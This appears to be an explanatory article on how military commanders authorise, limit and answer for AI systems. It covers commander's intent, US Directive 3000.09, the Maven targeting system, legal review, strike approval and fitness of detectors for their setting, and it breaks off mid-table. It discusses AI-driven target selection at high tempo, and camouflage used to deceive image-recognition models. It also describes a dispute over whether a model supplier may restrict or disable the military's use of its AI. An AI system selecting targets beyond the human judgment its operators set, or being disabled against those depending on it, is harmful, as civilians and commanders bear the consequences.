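# How Commanders Decide to Use Military AI: Intent, Authority and Accountability

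## Commanders, their intent and the kinds of military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence reports, propose targets, plan operations and, in some weapons, pick out what to strike. A commander, meaning an officer with lawful authority over a military force, must approve each system's use in an operation, set limits on that use and answer for the results.

Suppose a commander's force must open the road to a besieged town tomorrow morning. This evening a staff officer offers a program that searches drone video for enemy vehicles and ranks what it finds. The commander can approve the program, approve it with limits, or reject it, perhaps because nobody has tried it over snow. The limits might be that the force uses it only tomorrow, on the open stretch of road, to find vehicles and not people, and that an analyst checks every find against another source. CSET, a research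 centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set limits of this sort on the time, place and context in which their forces may use AI decision aids, since AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

Good limits on military AI depend on the purpose of the operation. A program that finds vehicles well may still be the wrong tool if the goal is to get food into a town without wrecking the only bridge. Armies have a standard way of telling everyone the purpose of an operation, called the commander's intent.

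### Commander's intent

The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and of how things should stand when it ends. In the U.S. Army's command manual, *Mission Command* (2019), the statement may have three parts. The purpose places the unit's job within the larger operation, so that subordinates know why they are doing it. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground. They are not tied to any single unit, and the commander gives a reason for each. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants afterwards for the enemy, the ground, civilians and the force itself.

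For the road, the purpose might be to get medicine to the town's hospital before Friday. The key tasks might be to hold the bridge and to keep enemy guns out of range of the road. The end state might be an open road, a bridge that still carries lorries, and villagers still in their homes. If the program ranks a column of enemy vehicles first while the column is crossing the bridge, a gunner who has seen only the ranking may destroy the vehicles and the bridge. Knowing the intent would give the gunner a reason to wait, or at least to ask.

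The Army expects commanders to write their intent themselves and, where they can, deliver it face to face, so that people can ask what a phrase means. It should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, left the rest of his orders to his staff but drafted the intent himself, describing it as "usually the shortest of all paragraphs" but "always the most important".

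During planning, the commander's statement of intent guides the staff's choice of options. Once the operation starts, it sets the limits within which a subordinate may depart from the plan. This second use matters most here because a commander who decides to use an AI system must also state the limits on what it may do.

British wording emphasises the subordinate's duty to act on the commander's intent. The passage on command in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* combines a clear expression of intent with the freedom of subordinates to act on it and a duty to fulfil it, without further orders if necessary. It does not list the parts of intent. The Centre for Army Leadership (2024), a British Army body, counts the responsibility to act on a superior's intent among the founding principles of command, and wants leaders to give "a reason why". The difference from American wording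 is mostly one of emphasis, since American subordinates also have a duty to use their initiative when orders no longer fit.

NATO's manuals on planning (*AJP-5*) and the conduct of operations (*AJP-3*) both summarise the idea as centralised intent and decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in a defence journal, objects that the idea is empty if superiors delegate only execution, because subordinates do the executing even in the rigid Russian system. It argues that only the intent should come from the top, and that subordinates should decide as much of the rest as they can. The article also complains that writers keep replacing "intent" with "planning" or "control".

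Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, otherwise warmly advocate initiative, but they describe mission command in passing as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". The slip matters, at least for AI. Mission command centralises only the purpose, so the commander needs somebody below who can make a new plan. If the plan itself is centralised, the commander needs only correct execution from below, which a machine might well supply.

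### Mission command and the subordinate who understands

In mission command, superiors state what they want and why, and let subordinates decide much of how to achieve it. The approach is usually traced to the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers began looking for a way to run large armies over wide battlefields. Officers on the spot often knew more about a battle than the general staff did, and they could respond in time only if they had authority to act on what they saw.

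Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, gave the best-known justification for the idea. He thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force, and that a senior commander who kept intervening took over others' work and ended up with more than he could do. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888.

American officers borrowed from this tradition early. Under the Army's field regulations of 1905, commanders were to stress the object and leave the means open. Jensen and Kwon trace the modern revival to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep up with events, and to a 2012 paper by General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which prompted the revisions that led to the 2019 manual.

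Technology has always been part of the argument over mission command. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals delegated largely because nineteenth-century distances and speeds had made central command of a battle unworkable. If that was the main reason, better communications remove it, and some officers were already predicting in the 1990s that digital networks would end mission command. But Moltke's other reason for delegating would remain, because even a general with a perfect picture of the battlefield can make only so many decisions in an hour.

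All of this works only if subordinates can judge when to depart from a plan. The U.S. Army describes a junior leader who follows the plan until it plainly no longer suits the situation, then acts without waiting for new orders and reports when possible. Before departing from the plan, the leader has to judge whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. The leader cannot answer either question from a list of tasks without understanding what the tasks were meant to achieve.

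Two of the Army's own cases show the difference. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push into the interior, and left the method to him. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or a third Union force. Grant's instruction to break up Johnston's army did not include this, but Sherman inferred it from the statement that all the armies would move together.

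In July 1943 winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from where they should have landed to shield a seaborne invasion. Small groups cut communication lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever enemy positions they came across, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The plan had failed within hours, and the men pursued its purpose anyway. (Doctrine writers choose their successes, of course. An initiative that wrecked an operation would make a poor vignette.)

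Armies expect this understanding to develop before an order is given. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that trust between commander and subordinate can grow only out of shared experience, training and testing, and that a commander should give some subordinates more freedom than others. The Army's list of requirements for mission command starts with competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, and puts intent after them. A commander can convey intent in a short paragraph because its readers have years of training in common. It is disputed whether software could ever understand intent in this way. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier might one day state a commander's intent to an autonomous swarm, provided the two shared enough points of reference.

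### Authority and responsibility

Commanders can delegate authority, the recognised power to take a decision. But the U.S. Army states plainly that they cannot delegate responsibility, the obligation to answer for the result.

Suppose the commander on the road lets a captain decide which of the program's finds to act on. The captain now has that authority and answers to the commander for using it. The commander is still accountable for how the captain uses it, and for having chosen that captain, that program and those limits. Before delegating, a commander therefore has to judge the subordinate's ability and experience, decide which decisions only the commander may make, and supply the people, information and time the job needs. The commander also has to keep checking after the authority has been delegated.

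The program can't be accountable to anyone in the way the captain is, though officers may speak loosely of delegating a task to it. It has no career to lose, and no court can try it. Under the US military's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, personnel likewise remain responsible for developing, deploying and using the technology. Giving work to software therefore leaves the same people accountable, though it can make it harder to see which of them decided what.

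Responsibility in this sense is professional and wider than criminal guilt. It covers many more failures than the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for certain crimes of their subordinates.

### What each kind of system leaves to a person

"Military AI" ranges from a program that sorts reports to a missile that finds its own target. The useful way to classify these systems is by the decision a human still makes. For weapons, the standard American terms come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which also sets out who must approve such weapons. Decision-support software needs a separate category because the directive covers only weapons.

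| Kind of system | What the machine does | What remains with a person | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | Analyses, ranks, recommends | Whether to act, and on what | Software that lists possible targets |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Tracks, times the shot or homes in | Choosing the particular target or group | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets | Switching it on, watching, stopping it | A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles |
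| Autonomous weapon without such supervision | Selects and engages targets | Deciding beforehand where, when and against what to release it | A munition that circles an area and attacks radars it detects |

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what it means for an operator to "select" a target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group instead of a single object, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A weapon sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if it carries the same sensors as a semi-autonomous weapon.

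A weapon's category sometimes depends more on how people use it than on its hardware. For example, some homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the procedures were careless, the same munition would in effect select its own targets.

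These categories don't indicate how advanced the AI is. An autonomous weapon can run on simple rules about speed and heading, while a decision-support system may contain a large language model. The table also isn't ordered by danger. Software that only makes recommendations can still influence hundreds of strikes if the people approving those recommendations have no time to think.

A system with a person "in the loop" does not use force until that person acts, while a system with a person "on the loop" goes ahead unless that person steps in. If the operator is distracted or cut off by jamming, the first system does nothing and the second keeps firing. Semi-autonomous weapons put the operator in the loop for the choice of target, and supervised autonomous weapons put the operator on the loop. The Department's glossary contains neither of these common phrases. Its policy refers to "appropriate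 levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard that a commander might meet partly through decisions made before anyone switches the weapon on.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir produces for the US military. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have computers sort through drone footage from the Middle East and flag possible militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system now merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can list targets by type, rank them by importance, identify the friendly unit best placed to strike, and suggest a route and munitions. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Cameron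 Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" and that a commander could go from target to strike by clicking on a screen. Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of the system in late 2024. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic over the company's refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had turned to OpenAI and others.

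Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That total does not show how many of the targets Maven proposed, but it gives an idea of how quickly officers had to decide. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order goes out.

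Maven shows that the rules for military software can depend on whether it is labelled a weapon. The Department of Defense's directive covers weapon systems that cue targets to an operator or rank chosen targets. Separate software that does similar work and passes its results to a person who orders a strike appears to fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon, although the law governing the strike still applies.

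### Three legal duties in any attack

The people who plan, order and carry out an attack have three duties under the law of armed conflict, whatever tool helps them prepare it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states these duties most fully. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the core of all three duties as customary law.

Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. A lorry taking shells to an enemy battery is a lawful target, but the same model of lorry taking flour to a market is not, and the two may look exactly alike from above.

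Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A lone sniper on the roof of a full apartment block is a lawful target, but bringing down the block to kill the sniper would be a crime in almost any circumstances.

Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take before and during an attack: checking the target, choosing means and timing that spare civilians, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. For example, if an ammunition depot is next to a market and the attack can wait until evening, the attacker should wait until the stalls have closed.

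Image-recognition software may help with distinction, at least for objects that look military. Proportionality is harder to hand over to software because it means weighing civilian harm against the advantage the commander expects, which depends on what the operation is intended to achieve. The Department of Defense also links law and intent in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) and the commander's intent allow. A lawful strike can still violate the commander's intent, as destroying the bridge might.

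### The order of the decisions

The commander who has to answer the staff officer this evening enters partway through a series of decisions. Others have already decided that the armed forces may field the program and who may authorise its use. The commander now has to judge whether it suits this road, this weather and this enemy, and then turn the purpose of the operation into orders for people and limits for the machine. During the operation, somebody approves or rejects each recommendation. Where a system acts without further approval, somebody watches it and decides when to stop it. Somebody also has to record who decided what, and on what information. If the strike hits the wrong lorry, investigators, and perhaps a court, will use that record to identify the people who must answer for it.

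## Who must approve a system and who may authorise its use

Before the staff officer offers the vehicle-finding program to the commander on the road, several people far away have already approved it. A procurement office bought it, its supplier agreed to the terms, and lawyers may have reviewed it. Somebody also decided which officers may order a strike on what it finds. A weapon that picks its own targets would normally need two rounds of approval, each by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

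Approving a system makes it available to the force. Authority to use it on a particular occasion, or to attack a particular target, comes separately through the operation's chain of command and can be much narrower than the approval.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Each state runs its own review. No international body checks the result, and most states publish nothing.

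The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its own policy requires a similar review. The Department of Defense must check every planned purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon against domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

Lawyers who review a weapon decide only whether a force could use it lawfully. A rifle passes easily, although a soldier can commit murder with it. AI weapons are harder to review because their lawfulness depends so much on the setting. A seeker that can tell tanks from buses in open desert may be lawful there but indiscriminate in a crowded city. A careful reviewer can approve it with conditions, such as use only in open desert, but someone must then tell the commander, who otherwise cannot know that the approval is limited.

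Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". A state that thinks it is not may never have given such software a weapons review.

### Two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09

An American autonomous weapon normally needs two further approvals. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman must all agree. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them. Fielding means any operational use, so a service cannot skip the second review by using a prototype in operations.

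Earlier-stage research does not need this approval. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

The first review deals mostly with design and plans. The officials check that the weapon will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that the services plan to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The design must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets.

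One of the criteria requires the weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get new input from the operator. Officials in Washington cannot know what a commander will want years later, so they can only check that the design lets the commander set limits and that the weapon stays within them.

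By the second review, the services must have tested the weapon's performance and shown in testing that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Trained operators must be able to see its status and know how to switch functions on and off. The lawyers must have finished their review. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the use that could cause failures. A substantially changed weapon needs another senior review.

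The officials can approve a weapon that may sometimes err. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean eliminating risk by never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level. A single figure probably couldn't suit both an interceptor over open sea and a munition searching for tanks near a town, but without one, outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are.

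Many weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator chooses the targets. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack. A crew may have only seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles, so seeking approval for each shot could make the defence too slow. Supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects.

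Every exemption for an autonomous weapon covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. Suppose a base has an exempt gun that picks out and shoots down incoming drones. Its commander would need senior approval before letting it pick out people approaching the fence, even though the gun, the crew and the off switch would be the same. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, have an explicit duty to prevent such changes in use without approval. They must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training and approval.

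The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure whether one applies can ask the working group. But the service, which usually wants the weapon, appears to make the first judgment itself.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency. A waiver removes the senior review and its checklist, but a separate legal review is still required and the law of war still applies. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the AI measures Congress included in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

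### What the directive does not require or cover

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It provides for senior reviews because some weapons choose their targets without an operator. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, for example, a Pentagon official cites it to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

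The statement might be true of past practice, at least if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop, but it is wrong about the policy. A commander who believed it could make the serious mistake of assuming that somebody will confirm each target when the approved design does not require confirmation.

As Horowitz said in 2023, the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It requires senior officials to review certain weapons before anyone builds or fields them. How much protection this gives depends on who those officials are and how often they refuse approval.

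Mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber tools fall outside the directive, as does software that is not part of a weapon, such as the program on the road. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this boundary is out of date because the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that delivers the explosive.

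The argument is strong where officers have little time to question the software's output, but weaker where an analyst checks every find against another source. Treating all such software as a weapon could also require three very senior people to review mapping and logistics programs personally, so a workable rule would probably have to depend on how directly the output leads to a strike.

In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a separate policy, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which for a while restricted the use of AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before a strike. Agencies had to test the AI rigorously beforehand and have trained people oversee the estimate and answer for it. These requirements applied whether or not the software was part of a weapon.

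### The changes under way in Washington

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum behind that framework. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum and its "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Officials had 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems.

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, the same 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 rules described here.

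The memorandum gives few instructions on what the new directive should contain. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the administration's wider policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". AI systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is a sensible engineering requirement, but someone could meet it by correcting a system after it had struck the wrong target. The 2023 standard is stricter because it requires human judgment over the use of force. Loosening that standard would therefore be a significant change, even if the revision kept the controllability requirement.

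The memorandum also makes commanders accountable for certain obligations. Its section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. It does not list harm to foreign civilians in a strike, although the memorandum's opening paragraph mentions AI's potential to reduce such harm. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses even the civil-liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

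Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary asking what was shaping the revision, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was less worried, arguing that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons and that Congress could make better use of the moment by requiring in law that humans decide on the use of force.

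Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine manual in April and foresaw a larger role for AI in choosing targets. American staffs learn from this manual how to choose targets, match them to weapons and assess the results. The manual does not approve systems or authorise strikes, but because staffs train on it, it could make machine-generated target lists routine without any change to the weapons directive.

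The defence bill for fiscal 2027 might set firmer limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports the bill's approval in committee. According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require reports to Congress on incidents.

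The provision on planning attacks is broader than Directive 3000.09 and would cover the program on the road if the staff used it to plan a strike. But the bill repeats the directive's key phrase without defining the judgment it requires. An officer could claim to have met the requirement whether they spent an hour on a target or clicked "approve" after ten seconds.

None of this is law yet. The Senate version had not reached the floor when NOTUS wrote about it, and the House and Senate must agree on one text before the president can sign it. Congress was still working on the annual bill on 3 December 2026, according to "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

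### Whether a supplier may set limits of its own

The company that makes a program may also try to limit its use. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was by then part of the Maven targeting system, refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

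Anthropic based its case on reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as accepting that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The company was otherwise willing to adapt its terms for the Pentagon.

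The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer for military operations and a company does not. NSPM-11 therefore orders agencies to ensure that no supplier can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The commander on the road would surely agree with part of this, since no commander wants a supplier to switch off the program overnight.

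A contract clause differs from an off switch, though, because officers can plan around a restriction that everyone knew about when they signed. If the restriction reflects a real weakness in the model, they should want to know. The harder disagreement is over a use that the law permits but the maker thinks is unsafe. The Pentagon can argue that its own reviews exist to catch unreliable weapons. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the Pentagon may rewrite or waive those reviews whenever it likes, while a contract binds both sides.

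The argument was mostly about future uses, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. In the Iran campaign, Claude reportedly helped people identify and plan targets, which neither of Anthropic's restrictions covered. The company had drawn roughly the same line as Directive 3000.09, between weapons and the software that supports them. That line is blurry because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

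The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case"). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

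NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to the White House within 30 days. According to Breaking Defense, these exceptions could let the National Security Agency keep using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The government evidently considers the company's products both a risk and hard to do without.

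### British, Australian, NATO and UN standards

Britain's wording is close to the American. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a UK Ministry of Defence policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The British government has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, a political commitment with no counterpart in the American directive. A later British rulebook on AI safety, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the armed forces. It would therefore cover a British commander's vehicle-finding program whether or not the program counts as a weapon.

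In 2019, Australia described a "system of control" to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. Legal review, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures each limit what a weapon can do, so control does not depend on any single stage. One careless operator should therefore not be enough to cause a disaster, but everyone involved may assume that somebody else will catch an error.

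Each NATO country approves its own weapons, although the members agreed in 2021 on principles for responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, human responsibility and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. A NATO commander may therefore have an American unit that is allowed to use a certain system and a British unit that is not. The commander has to know which units may use the system before writing the plan.

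Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have ratified. A draft by the convention's expert group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states could not make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. They could keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those weapons once they no longer needed them.

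The group was urged to finish this work "with a view to future negotiations". Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the main disagreement in a Reuters interview that ThePrint carried in March 2026. Russia and the United States, among others, think existing law is enough. Other governments see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines.

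The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but the agreement was thin. Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon. Greece preferred an earlier wording to the new phrase, "control and human judgment", and accepted the change only because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Since this point needed clarifying, the diplomats probably have not settled how much control humans should have.

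The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an "instrument", and left the question of whether it will be binding until the end.

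Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might fall short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Commanders will get no new treaty from these talks before 2028, so they must keep working under existing law and their own country's policy.

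### Who may order the strike

Once a force has a system, the rules of engagement govern its use in an operation. These rules are often stricter than the law. A government might forbid all fire across a border, or require a general's consent for any strike inside a town even though the law of war would let a captain decide. American forces have standing rules that the defence secretary approves, and commanders ask for additions to suit the operation. A subordinate commander may usually tighten the rules for the unit but cannot loosen them without higher approval.

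Authority to approve a strike is delegated down the same chain of command. The commander on the road may hold it for enemy vehicles in the open and delegate it to a captain for the night. Authority to strike sensitive targets may stay with a headquarters hundreds of miles away. If a program labels an object "enemy vehicle, high confidence", the label does not change who may approve a strike.

In American practice, how senior the approving officer must be depends partly on the expected harm to civilians. The staff estimates collateral damage using the five-level method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2012). Each level requires closer analysis than the one before, and the last includes an estimate of civilian casualties. If that estimate exceeds what the operation's rules allow a commander to accept, the decision goes to someone more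 senior, in some cases as high as the defence secretary or the president.

It makes sense to refer hard cases to a senior officer, who usually has more legal advice, a wider view of the campaign and less of a stake in the particular fight. But referral takes time, which gives everyone below that officer a reason to hope for a low estimate.

An estimate of civilian deaths depends on the information behind it. The American method does not account for unknown passers-by or secondary explosions. If the road program misclassifies a bus queue as a row of fence posts, the staff may put expected civilian deaths at zero. That error misleads the person who decides and leaves the decision with a captain when it should have gone to a general. This is a good reason to regulate AI that estimates civilian harm at least as carefully as AI that finds targets.

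A low estimate of civilian casualties does not by itself make a strike proportionate, because proportionality also depends on the value of the target. "New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIL" (*USA Today*, April 2016) describes American rules for that campaign that took both into account. The rules were permissive, but they tied the civilian risk commanders could accept to the target's value and location, with a limit of ten expected casualties in some areas.

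### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

Israel's military issued a much flatter rule within hours of the Hamas attack. *The New York Times* investigated the rule in "Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians" (December 2024). The newspaper reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

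The order, issued at one in the afternoon, authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a far wider range of targets than in earlier Gaza wars, including the lowest-ranking fighters, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In previous conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be harmed. They could sometimes risk five civilian lives, and only rarely ten or more.

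The order changed who could decide, whom they could attack and how much harm they could accept. Any one of these changes would have led to more strikes. Together they removed most of the cases in which a mid-ranking officer would have had to ask a superior. The new target lists were also long, and Israel was using AI systems, including one called Lavender, to help fill them.

A fixed number is easy to understand and hard for an officer under pressure to argue away, and a strike above it still has to go to someone senior. Israeli commanders approved some strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians each. But the number does not vary with the target. Twenty expected deaths might be defensible when the target is a commander directing an attack, but very hard to defend when it is a junior fighter asleep at home. The law still requires the officer to tell these cases apart,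 but when an order puts both within the same officer's authority, it is easy to treat the limit as an allowance.

A second order, on 8 October, posed the same danger on a larger scale. It allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, a limit that 25 strikes endangering 20 civilians each would reach. Military officials told the newspaper this was a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might treat it as a quota to fill. The military dropped the daily limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they thought lawful.

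The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters' efforts to hide among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza. It argued that these conditions affected the choice of targets and the precautions that were feasible.

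Those facts are relevant to proportionality. An enemy who fights from beneath apartment blocks makes almost every strike more dangerous to civilians, and defeating an attacker who has just killed more than a thousand people is an important military aim. But they are a weaker reason to apply one figure to every target. From November 2023 the military tightened some rules, and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

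## Judging whether the system is fit for the situation

Suppose the makers of the commander's vehicle-finding program tested it on summer video of desert highways, where it did well. Tomorrow's road runs through snow-covered farmland, and much of the traffic will be vans and tractors taking families away from the fighting. All the program's approvals are still valid, but none of the people who gave them had these conditions in mind.

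Software that learns from examples works best on things that resemble those examples. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), the CSET report on decision aids, illustrates the problem with flood maps. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. Operators can't always tell when performance drops. A program that fails over snow may give no warning and just draw fewer boxes around vehicles, so the screen looks the same as it would if the road were empty.

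The enemy can also change the setting on purpose. Russian forces in Ukraine have put striped camouflage on trucks to confuse image-recognition models, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Few training sets contain striped trucks, and a test cannot cover camouflage that appears after the test ends.

### The same detector on two roads

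Even if a detector has the same error rates everywhere, its flags are much less reliable in some places than in others, because the mix of military and civilian traffic differs. A hypothetical detector flags 90% of the military vehicles it films and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. The table shows its results on roads ranging from one near the front to one full of refugees.

| | Road near the front | Road full of refugees |
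|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 10 |
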